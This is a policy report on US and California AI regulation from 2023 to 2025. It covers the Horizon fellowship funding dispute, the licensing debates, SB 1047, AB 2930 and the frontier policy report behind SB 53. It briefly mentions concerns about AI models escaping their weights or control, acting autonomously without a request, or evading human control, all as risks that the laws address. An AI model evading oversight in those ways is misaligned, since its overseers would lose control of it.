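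Both organizations also denied screening applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk, but the early recruitment documents complicate that denial. In the 2021 advertisement, Open Philanthropy sought people whose interests or background related to the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology. In an August 2022 version, it mentioned candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also promised ideological diversity and said it expected no particular worldview. Recruiting people for their interest in a subject is different from screening them for their beliefs about it, but it will probably attract many people who hold those beliefs.

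Nobody showed that a bill on discrimination failed because of a Horizon fellow. Researchers have since run experiments on whether extinction warnings distract the public from present harms, but those experiments cannot show how a Senate office uses its time. There is better support for what Raji told Bordelon, that the other network had far more money and was much better coordinated. In late September, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Algorithmic Justice League, Data for Black Lives and Public Citizen held a Capitol Hill briefing on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended.

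### The plan to license AI developers

The charge that safety advocates would protect large companies was mostly about licensing. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government might require licenses and tests for models above a certain level of capability, according to DP Tribune's *Should AI development require a license*. Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published a short framework for an AI law on September 8. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

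Under the outline from Senator Blumenthal's office, companies would register with an independent oversight body if they made "sophisticated general-purpose" models such as GPT-4, or if their models served high-risk purposes such as face recognition. To get a license, they would have to manage risks, test models before release, govern their training data and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share enforcement.

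Many of the other proposals came from the ethics camp's usual agenda. People would be able to sue when an AI system violated their civil rights or privacy. Companies using AI for consequential decisions would have to tell the people affected and offer human review. Independent researchers would get the data they needed to evaluate models, and the public would get a database of models and incidents. The senators also wanted export controls on advanced AI and strict limits on generative AI for children.

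Raji objected that only some companies could cope with licensing, which "concentrates existing monopolies". A fixed cost weighs more heavily on small companies. If tests, audits and legal work cost every license holder $5 million a year, they would take half the budget of a start-up with $10 million, but only 0.5% of the budget of a company that spends $1 billion a year. Free-market critics had made the same argument. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center told the Washington Examiner that new companies might lack the time or cash for the legal process. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* compared a license to a "golden ticket" that its holder has and its rivals do not.

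Licensing would also be difficult to apply to open-source models. Once a developer publishes a model, many people can change it and pass it on, so there may be no single company to hold the license. Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023) reported that some observers feared the policy would harm open-source models first.

Levine argued instead that rules for frontier models would burden companies that already had vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and leave start-ups free because they were building less dangerous systems. That would be largely true of a law that applied only to models costing hundreds of millions of dollars to train, at least until a start-up tried to build one. The argument fits the Blumenthal-Hawley framework less well, because the senators set no threshold for "sophisticated", and a small company selling face recognition would have needed a license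 whatever its model cost.

The large companies disagreed about licensing. Altman wanted it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June that licensing "looks like picking winners", Bordelon noted, even though critics counted Anthropic among the likely winners. Google and IBM preferred to let existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields. This disagreement weakens the theory that licensing was simply the industry's plan, though it does not show who would have profited from licensing.

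Sarah Myers West, the AI Now Institute's managing director, had objected to licensing on other grounds after the May hearing. She feared a "superficial checkbox exercise" in which companies would point to their licenses and still face no real liability, according to AI Now Institute's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*. Gebru and her co-authors had used the same phrase in their April brief on the EU's AI Act. The framework partly addressed the concern about liability by combining licenses with a right to sue. Anna Lenhart, a researcher who had led an AI ethics initiative at IBM, welcomed the framework but doubted that one body could know enough about self-driving cars, health care and housing, according to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023).

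On the safety side, the Future of Life Institute, with Encode (then called Encode Justice), endorsed a licensing system similar to the senators'. They sent their letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (October 25, 2023), to Schumer, his three Senate allies and four House members. The two groups wanted independent evaluators to look for bias and discrimination as well as loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Before releasing an advanced system, a developer would have to demonstrate that it was ethical, fair, safe and reliable, and that its benefits outweighed its risks. The groups also asked Congress to reject the "false choice" between addressing documented harms and addressing future catastrophes.

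Licensing therefore came closest to splitting the two camps in Washington that year, but it does not count as a split by the standard used for the other laws. West had spoken about the idea almost four months before the framework appeared, and Raji spoke for herself. No AI ethics organization is known to have formally opposed the senators' text. The text was also only an outline, so neither camp had to decide whether to accept particular definitions, penalties or exemptions.

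### What the network is known to have influenced

Open Philanthropy's grantees promoted licensing to Congress. Bordelon reported that in April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network and wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. He asked them to keep the document off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said he wanted the proposal kept private because it was unfinished. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, also called for licenses at a Senate hearing, according to *Even The Politicians Thought the Open Letter Made No Sense*, a hostile commentary. CSET's director told a House committee in June that the government might need a new agency to license AI software, and CSET later cited that testimony in its analysis of the Blumenthal-Hawley framework.

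All this evidence documents lobbying or advice, but it does not show that either put licensing into the framework. Altman had proposed licenses to Blumenthal and Hawley in their subcommittee, so they could have taken the idea from him or from several other witnesses.

There is less evidence about the fellows, and Bordelon identified no clause that a fellow wrote. Open Philanthropy had listed "drafting legislation" among the duties of congressional fellows, and photographs showed at least two Horizon fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI in September. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. Heinrich's office said senior aides supervised its fellow. Young's office said its biosecurity fellow had limited involvement in AI, and the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors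 and research.

The framework's contents also count against the stronger charge, that the fellows were there to make Congress care only about extinction. Any such effort had little success with Blumenthal, whose outline covered face recognition, civil-rights lawsuits and AI's effects on employment. It also included strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff.

A better example of the agenda that Raji feared came the following spring. Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues proposed federal oversight of only the largest models, to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office. Romney had heard Alstott testify in September 2023 and said that the testimony of Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". His reaction makes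 it plausible that the testimony influenced the proposal, but that is still an inference from the order of events.

RAND claimed a more direct effect on the executive branch. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming White House action. Organizations have reason to exaggerate their influence to their own staff, and his claim concerned presidential policy, not the bills before Congress.

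### The funding charge from 2023 to 2026

Horizon kept growing after Politico's report. The largest grants it received in 2024 were $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings. Both organizations manage donor-advised funds, in which donors deposit money and later recommend where it goes. The filings name the fund but usually not the donor, so outsiders still cannot tell from them how much of Horizon's budget comes from its first funder.

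By July 2026 Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni, and over 90% of the alumni had taken full-time policy and government jobs, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). It had added senior fellowships paying at least $190,000 and a "rapid response" program that sends experienced people to executive-branch offices. Its past hosts included the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party and the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, so the program had kept its access under a Republican administration. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, so the funder's name differs between older and newer reports on the network.

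Some effective altruists dismissed Politico's coverage as bad faith. But one commenter on *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a discussion on the movement's forum, thought the ties between the movement's funders and AI companies deserved a debate, because they might discourage the funders from paying for public campaigns to pause AI. Raji had nearly the opposite worry, that the funders' money made Washington too afraid of catastrophe.

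Others soon used the charge too. The Washington Examiner repeated Stretton's remark about industry staffers in its account of Horizon. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, or rules that would serve its own interests, according to *Silicon Valley scares AI security advocates*. His accusation resembled Raji and Venkatasubramanian's worry that licensing would entrench the leading AI companies, but he spoke for an administration that wanted fewer rules.

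In 2025, while defending a lawsuit by Musk over its conversion to a for-profit business, OpenAI used the case to subpoena several nonprofits that had criticized the conversion. Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that Tyler Johnston, founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, learned on August 19 that a man was at the door with legal papers. A sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin of Encode at home at dinnertime. In an account quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #15*, Calvin wrote that OpenAI had demanded all of his private communications about SB 53, California's bill on large AI developers.

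According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to expose conflicts of interest. In The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit, that it was routine for a sheriff to serve subpoenas and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Calvin thought the company was using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics and denied that Musk was involved with Encode.

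Encode was indirectly linked to Musk. It had filed a brief in his lawsuit and received money from the Future of Life Institute, which he advised, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news. This link might justify questions about the lawsuit, but it is much weaker than the evidence about Horizon, whose first funder was never in doubt. It also doesn't obviously justify demanding an advocate's private messages about a state bill.

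There is little sign that this attack drew the two camps together, though both had reason to fear a company that searches its critics' files. None of the recipients named in these reports (Encode, The Midas Project and a coalition called CANI) is clearly an AI ethics organization, so ethics groups may not have felt attacked too. Nonprofits still worried about OpenAI after it finished its restructuring that October, though this doesn't mean they trusted each other. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) describes their doubts about the independence of its foundation.

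The best evidence of cooperation is a statement signed at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, before the subpoenas. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a safety organization that works on extreme risks, signed it with AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Raji signed too, a few weeks after her criticism of Open Philanthropy's network appeared in Politico. The signatories wanted independent testing, legal liability and regulators with power to punish companies, and they called action on existing harms "critical groundwork" for dealing with later risks, according to AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*. By signing, the Centre accepted the ethics camp's order of priorities, at least for that text.

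In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced a much larger coalition behind a declaration of "pro-human" principles for AI. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, describes its members as faith groups, unions, conservative media figures and progressive organizations. That is a broad alliance, but the description does not establish that ethics groups had joined. Civil-rights groups also kept making their own case, and in July The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) and its co-signatories asked a commission of House Democrats to make civil-rights protections the foundation of any comprehensive AI law, beginning with mandatory bias tests and liability for unintentional discrimination.

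## California in 2024: SB 1047 and the discrimination bill AB 2930

Congress had produced only outlines in 2023, but in 2024 California's legislators worked on two full bills, each close to one camp's main concern. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 dealt with catastrophic risk from frontier models, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930 dealt with discrimination by automated decision systems. AB 2930 died in the Senate on August 31, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 four weeks later. Very few organizations supported both bills, but the committee files show no safety organization opposing AB 2930 and no ethics organization opposing SB 1047.

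### How SB 1047 would have worked

SB 1047 applied to "covered models", which had to pass both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, according to a Senate staff analysis of the final text reproduced on CalMatters' legislative records page, *SB 1047* (2024). In the June draft, the thresholds were 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of that compute.

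If a company had planned, for example, a model that needed 2 × 10^26 operations and $150 million of computing, SB 1047 would have required the company, before training began, to protect the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The June draft required the protocol to name specific tests and the conditions for a shutdown, and it made senior staff responsible for following the protocol.

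After training the model, the company would have had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep the results, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage, or comparably grave harm, for example from a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid. If an unreasonable risk remained, the company would have been allowed to keep testing the model but not to release it or use it for anything else.

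The drafters had trouble deciding which harms to exclude. An earlier version of SB 1047 excluded any harm that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. The Assembly committee's staff pointed out that this might excuse the maker of a robot that stabbed people, because the maker could have stabbed them just as easily without the robot. The June amendments replaced the exclusion with a narrower one for information that was already public, such as a poison recipe in a library book.

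From 2026, the company would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. It would also have had to publish redacted copies of its protocol and the audit reports, send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. In the June draft, these incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and autonomous behavior that no user had requested, if either increased the risk of a critical harm.

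SB 1047 also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute had unsuccessfully asked the EU for customer checks on business users of general-purpose models.

Only the Attorney General could sue over most violations. People injured by a model got no new right to sue, although the Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff thought they could claim damages under ordinary injury law. In the version before that committee in the summer, the maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For the $150 million model, those penalties would be $15 million and $45 million. A court could order a model shut down or deleted only if it had caused death, injury, property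 damage or theft, or was an imminent threat to public safety.

Employees could report a developer to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that it was breaking these rules or that a covered model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground went well beyond existing law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct. In a June 2024 open letter, current and former employees of frontier AI companies had complained that many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, gave these protections as a reason for supporting the bill, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024).

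The last part of the bill was CalCompute, the public computing cluster for researchers, startups and community groups. California's Department of Technology estimated that an earlier version would cost about $7.5 million in the first year. This was less than a tenth of the computing cost of a single covered model, so CalCompute could not have competed with the large laboratories unless the state or private donors added far more money.

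### What the amendments changed

Wiener and the committees rewrote SB 1047 several times. The June amendments made it stricter in some ways, and the August 22 amendments mostly softened it.

| Provision | March 2024 | June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million; some fine-tuned models | Compute and cost thresholds, with regular updates by regulation |
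| Developer's main duty | Rule out hazardous capabilities or adopt safeguards | Give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm |
| Proof of compliance | Certification under penalty of perjury | Certification to a new state division | Statement to the Attorney General, with no perjury clause |
| Outside audits | Where appropriate | Compulsory from 2028 | Compulsory every year from 2026 |
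| New state body | Frontier Model Division | The division, under a five-member board | A nine-member board and no division |
| CalCompute | Consultants create the cluster | Consultants create the cluster | A consortium designs it, if the legislature provides money |

One of the June changes to SB 1047 responded to an industry complaint. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, trade associations argued that the bill required developers to certify a model as safe before training it, when there was not yet a model to test. Committee staff replied that a developer that could not certify its model could still train it with safeguards in place. The Assembly committee took the complaint more seriously and removed the advance certification. This made the bill stricter, because developers that certified their models had been exempt from most of its other duties.

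Developers of open-source models had feared they would need to build a "kill switch" into software they gave away. The June text limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. Fine-tuning, in which someone trains an existing model further on new data, remained a harder problem. The original developer stayed responsible for a fine-tuned copy unless whoever fine-tuned it had used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the original threshold.

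The Assembly committee's staff doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety after others had retrained it that much. They cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which they estimated at about 200,000 tokens. GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens. Someone else could therefore change a model's behavior with a tiny fraction of the original training data, and the original developer might be held responsible for the result.

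The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" made this less of a threat. The new standard concerned the developer's conduct, as in an ordinary negligence case, rather than whether the model would pose an unreasonable risk. A developer that had taken sensible precautions would therefore have had a defense even if someone later misused its model. Senate staff wrote that the Assembly's amendments "drastically narrow the requirements imposed on developers". That description fits the changes to the legal standard, the perjury clause and the abolished division, but the final text also brought the compulsory audits forward by two years. The Future of Life Institute had asked for independent audits in the spring.

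The pricing rules, which Economic Security California Action had argued for most in April, may have been dropped from the bill, since the staff summary of the final text does not mention them. The group still wanted Newsom to sign. In *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, the group's director, Teri Olle, described the bill as a way to hold large technology companies accountable.

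### What AB 2930 required

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) describes the bill's June 24 text, which covered software that made a consequential decision about someone or was a "substantial factor" in it. These included decisions about housing, jobs, education, credit, government benefits and parts of criminal justice.

AB 2930 would have required the developer of software that ranks job applicants to assess it before selling it and every year afterwards. The assessment had to explain the software's purpose and outputs, the personal information it processed, the risk of unlawful discrimination, the developer's measures against that risk, and how the rankings had been checked for validity. A retailer that bought the software could rely on this assessment if it used the software as intended and did not substantially modify it. Otherwise it had to carry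 out its own. If either company's assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination, that company could not sell or use the software until the risk had been reduced.

Before the software ranked an applicant, the retailer would have had to tell that person which characteristics it measured, how they would affect the decision, and what the latest assessment had found. Afterwards, the applicant could have gotten a simple explanation of the main factors and the software's role, and could have corrected wrong data.

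The right to opt out was much weaker. An applicant could ask for a different process only if the software alone made the decision and an alternative was technically feasible. The retailer could refuse if a manager made the final choice after seeing the software's rankings. The committee's list of rights also includes no right to appeal the decision itself.

By then, rights groups had won one important change. An earlier draft covered only software that was the "controlling factor" in a decision. A coalition that included TechEquity, Oakland Privacy and SEIU California, the state council of a service workers' union, warned that employers could escape the law by having a person rubber-stamp the software's recommendations, according to the committee analysis in CalMatters' *AB 2930* (2024). The new wording covered software whose output could alter the result. The coalition had also asked for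 independent auditors, but the June text still let companies assess their own products, which made it less strict than SB 1047 on that point.

Employers with fewer than 55 workers did not have to assess their software unless it had affected at least 1,000 people in the previous year. The state's privacy agency could fine companies up to $10,000 per violation, and each day of use without a required assessment counted separately, so a month of use could bring $300,000 in fines. Public prosecutors could seek $25,000 per violation for discrimination, but first had to give the company 45 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem. Unlike AB 331, Bauer-Kahan's similar bill of the year before, AB 2930 did not let individuals sue. Its last version, dated August 28, left enforcement to the state's Civil Rights Department alone.

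### Who supported each bill

The two Senate Judiciary analyses list very different supporters. Most of SB 1047's 41 supporters in April were AI safety groups, startups and investors. They included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute, the research groups Redwood Research, FAR AI and Apart Research, and the AI companies Imbue and Elicit. None of the 41 was clearly an ethics organization, though ForHumanity, which drafts audit rules for AI systems, is hard to classify as either an ethics or a safety group.

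AB 2930 had 13 supporters in July, including TechEquity, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Consumer Reports, the Greenlining Institute (which works on racial and economic justice), Legal Aid at Work and an association of employment lawyers. Economic Security California Action was the only organization on both lists.

The Assembly, whose privacy committee also listed conditional positions, had a little more overlap. The table combines the committee lists from both houses.

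| Organization | SB 1047 | AB 2930 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Security California Action | Co-sponsor | Support |
| SEIU California | Support | Support if amended |
| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended | Support if amended |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Support if amended | Oppose |
| Center for Democracy and Technology, Consumer Reports, Greenlining, TechEquity | Not listed | Support |
| ACLU California Action | Not listed | Oppose |
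| Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice | Co-sponsors | Not listed |
| Future of Life Institute | Support | Not listed |
| California Chamber of Commerce, Chamber of Progress | Oppose | Oppose |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, was prepared to support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it, but opposed AB 2930. In its letter on AB 2930, it objected to a "one-size-fits all" solution for government and business across many kinds of decision, and argued that the right standards depend heavily on context. ACLU California Action also opposed AB 2930, but the Senate analysis does not give its reason. The main disagreement over AB 2930 was therefore within the ethics camp, between these two civil-liberties groups and organizations such as TechEquity and Greenlining.

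Neither bill split the two camps by the standard used for the other laws. The Foundation's position on SB 1047 was conditional, and the committee analysis does not record what changes the Foundation wanted. No safety organization appears on the AB 2930 lists, so the safety camp's view of that bill is unknown.

AI Now, DAIR and Mozilla do not appear in the committee lists of supporters and opponents of SB 1047 from April, June or August. The lists do not show whether these groups stated a position elsewhere, and they do not cover individual ethics researchers. They are also unreliable for groups that did write to the committees. The June list omits the Future of Life Institute, a supporter in April and August. The August list omits SEIU California, a supporter in June, and names the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce as both a supporter and an opponent. None of the lists records a position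 from TechEquity, but the Assembly committee's staff quoted its principles in their analysis of SB 1047, including one that developers should have to prove their tools do no harm.

The opponents of the two bills overlapped far more than the supporters did. Of the nine trade associations against SB 1047 in April, eight also opposed AB 2930 in the Assembly. In one letter they objected to regulating large models, and in another to regulating high-risk decisions too broadly. A bill's content seems to have mattered less to them than to the nonprofits, although Microsoft and the human-resources software company Workday supported an early version of AB 2930.

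### Unions, artists and women's groups in September

SB 1047's coalition broadened after the legislature had passed the bill and only Governor Newsom's decision remained. SEIU California and the Latino Community Foundation had joined by June 18, but most of the well-known supporters joined in September. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA and two women's groups, the National Organization for Women (NOW) and Fund Her, each wrote to Newsom in the first half of that month, according to The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024).

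On September 19, a joint letter published by the voice actors' association NAVA (2024) asked Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill requiring developers to disclose information about their training data. Less than a week later, more than 120 actors and producers, including J.J. Abrams, Mahershala Ali and Shonda Rhimes, signed their own letter, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*.

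Some supporters of SB 1047 had reasons that did not depend on the safety camp's main argument, about extinction. In *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women*, NOW's statement on the veto, Nunes argued that unregulated AI disproportionately harms vulnerable people and that companies should be legally responsible for those harms. Adam Conover, a comedian and critic of AI, dismissed talk of a robot uprising but still backed the bill, according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill*.

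None of this shows that the ethics camp had joined, since a performers' union or a women's organization is not an AI ethics organization. Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, comes closer. It sponsored a petition for SB 1047 that drew more than 7,000 signatures, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the effective altruism movement's forum. If Accountable Tech counts as an ethics organization, the final version of SB 1047 is a case of alignment, though a weak one.

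### Science fiction and present harms

The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, wrote that SB 1047 would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction" about machines run amok. This resembles Bender's complaint to Congress about "fantasy scenarios", but in the California committee files it came from industry rather than an ethics group.

Senate staff answered that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, took the risks seriously and supported the bill. They also pointed out that seven leading AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to test their systems for dangers including biological and cyber risks. The second point is the better reply to the Chamber's claim that the threats had "no basis in reality", because companies had already agreed to test for some of them.

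The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff made a weaker case. Their examples of the danger included two attacks from 2017, an Islamic State drone attack and the WannaCry computer attack, and the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. None involved anything like a frontier model, and WannaCry spread through an ordinary flaw in Windows. Wiener's office had told the committee that existing models could not cause the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent. The bill was a precaution against future models, as its supporters said, so past incidents could not show whether it was needed.

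A different worry, familiar from Washington in 2023, was that attention to catastrophic risk would displace work on existing harms. The summer of 2024 seems at first to fit that worry. The legislature passed SB 1047, the catastrophic-risk bill, but let AB 2930, the discrimination bill, die three days after the Assembly voted on SB 1047. In a September analysis of state AI laws, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that no other state effort had generated as much discussion and controversy as SB 1047. Some of that attention might otherwise have gone to AB 2930.

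Automated-decision bills were failing in California before Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. A 2020 bill that would have required companies to test such systems for bias failed in an Assembly committee, and AB 331 failed in the Assembly Appropriations Committee in 2023. AB 2930 got further than either, in the same year that SB 1047 drew so much attention. AB 2930's opponents in July included insurers, banks, hospitals, Google and Verizon, and their opposition is probably enough to explain its difficulties.

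Bauer-Kahan evidently did not see the two bills as rivals. She chaired the committee that made SB 1047 stricter in June, and she voted for it on the Assembly floor. While SB 1047 was on his desk, Newsom also signed several AI bills on more immediate problems, including AB 2602 and AB 1836, which protect performers against unauthorized digital replicas (Fortune, 2024). Wiener replied to the charge by saying that SB 1047 would not address all of AI's risks and harms but was a necessary step.

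### Would SB 1047 have protected large companies?

The Chamber of Progress also argued that the bill would entrench the leading developers, because a new company with an original model would face the full duties, while "derivative" models built on existing ones would not. Wiener answered that the duties applied only to a handful of developers with more than $100 million to spend on a model, and that nearly all startups would have no new duties.

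The Chamber had noticed a real defect in the bill. The Assembly committee's staff found that a developer could copy its own model onto other hardware and claim the copy was an exempt derivative. Their amendments closed this loophole in June.

Wiener's answer was correct about the text, but it did not persuade many startups. By the end of August the bill had about 160 listed opponents, most of them small technology companies, along with the startup investor Y Combinator. Hardly any of them could have trained a covered model, so they had more reason to fear the bill's indirect effect on the open-source models that larger companies give away and many startups build products on. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability for other people's misuse would make developers less willing to publish their models. The later amendments reduced that liability, but nobody could show in advance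 how developers would react.

The bill would have been a modest burden for a new competitor at the frontier. Even at $5 million a year, the figure used earlier to illustrate the cost of a license, compliance would have added 5% to the cost of a $100 million training run. That would have been a disadvantage against a richer rival, but a much smaller one than the cost of computing.

In the spring, Economic Security California Action had made the opposite argument, that startups needed the pricing rules to compete with the largest companies, which already dominated the market. This argument was stronger for the March version than for the final one, which may have dropped those rules and offered only a plan for CalCompute. By then, the arguments that SB 1047 would help small companies or do them much harm had both become weak.

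### How both bills failed

AB 2930 passed the Assembly 50 to 14 and reached the Senate floor. On August 31, the last day to pass bills that session, the Senate moved it to the inactive file at the request of Senator Thomas Umberg, who chaired the Judiciary Committee. The official history in CalMatters includes no reason for the move. Because the two-year session was ending, this killed the bill, and senators never had to cast a recorded vote on the final text.

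SB 1047 fared much better in the legislature. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, and the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on August 28. The Senate approved the amended bill 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

In his veto message, reproduced by CalMatters, Newsom rejected several of the industry's arguments. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that California might need its own rules if Congress did nothing.

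His first objection was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The bill partly addressed this by letting the state update the compute threshold. But under the June draft, only the legislature could change the $100 million cost threshold, so a model that cost less would have been exempt however dangerous it was. The objection looks stronger now than it did at the time, because Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that it had trained several frontier models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

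Newsom also wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. He pointed to guidance the US AI Safety Institute was preparing and to risk analyses by his own agencies. A working group he convened after the veto took up the question of evidence in 2025. His argument is harder to sustain when the danger comes from models that do not exist yet, because the strongest evidence would be a catastrophe, and he said the state should not wait for one. SB 1047 would have produced some of the missing evidence by requiring developers to test their models and keep the results.

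Newsom's remaining objection was that SB 1047 did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He complained that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is accurate in that a developer's duties would have been the same whether its customers used the model to write recipes or to run a power station, though the duties concerned only the risk of critical harm. AB 2930 did base its rules on the kind of decision a system made and the information it used. But that bill was never sent to Newsom, and his veto message for SB 1047 is not evidence that he would have signed it.

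## California in 2025: The frontier policy report and SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics how California should regulate frontier models. Senator Wiener drew on their June 2025 report to expand SB 53 from a modest whistleblower bill into a transparency bill for the largest AI developers. Ethics and safety organizations both supported it, which they had not clearly done for SB 1047. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, after legislators removed several of its strongest provisions.

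### Who wrote the report and how the draft changed

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, led the working group. The other contributors came from the same three institutions and included Deborah Raji, who had criticized Open Philanthropy's Washington network in 2023. The 24 outside reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his skepticism about claims of AI's capabilities. All of them took part as individuals, not on behalf of any organization.

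The group published its draft on March 18, 2025 and the final version on June 17. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) summarizes more than 60 comments on the draft. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them. The summary does not name the commenters, so it does not show what either camp asked for, but some comments are easy to associate with one camp. Requests for rules on particular uses of AI, and for more attention to jobs, match the ethics camp's usual concerns. Comments about "red lines" and the growing evidence of severe risks sound more like the safety camp. Some commenters considered compute thresholds necessary, while others wanted the group to reject them more firmly.

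The final version has new paragraphs on evidence that models could help novices make weapons or could evade human control. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The group added material on whistleblowers who are not employees and on models that developers use only internally. It strengthened its criticism of compute thresholds and noted that a model's impact depends on the type of use as well as the number of users, with employment, housing and criminal justice among its examples. The revisions addressed some concerns of each camp, but the group added the evidence on weapons and loss of control to the main text and treated most of the comments on particular uses as outside its remit.

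### Evidence before standards

Newsom had objected that SB 1047 was not based on enough evidence. Bommasani and colleagues replied, in effect, that much of the evidence is missing because companies hold it, and that early laws should make them produce it. They also thought legislators did not have to wait for harm to occur, and wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm.

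"The California Report on Frontier AI Policy" accepted that developers know the most about their own models, but gave historical reasons not to rely on the developers' word. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies publicly stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modeled global warming fairly accurately while the company called such projections speculative. The report's slogan, "trust but verify", came from this argument.

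The group wanted developers to disclose more about how they acquire training data, their safety practices, their security, how they test models before release, and what happens once people use them. It relied on a 2024 index that gave major developers an average score of 34% for openness about training data and 15% for openness about their models' effects.

Bommasani and colleagues also wanted people outside the companies to test models, and favored giving them a legal safe harbor like the one for people who test computer security in good faith. Companies' terms of service often prohibit such research, and a researcher who finds a flaw may be banned or sued.

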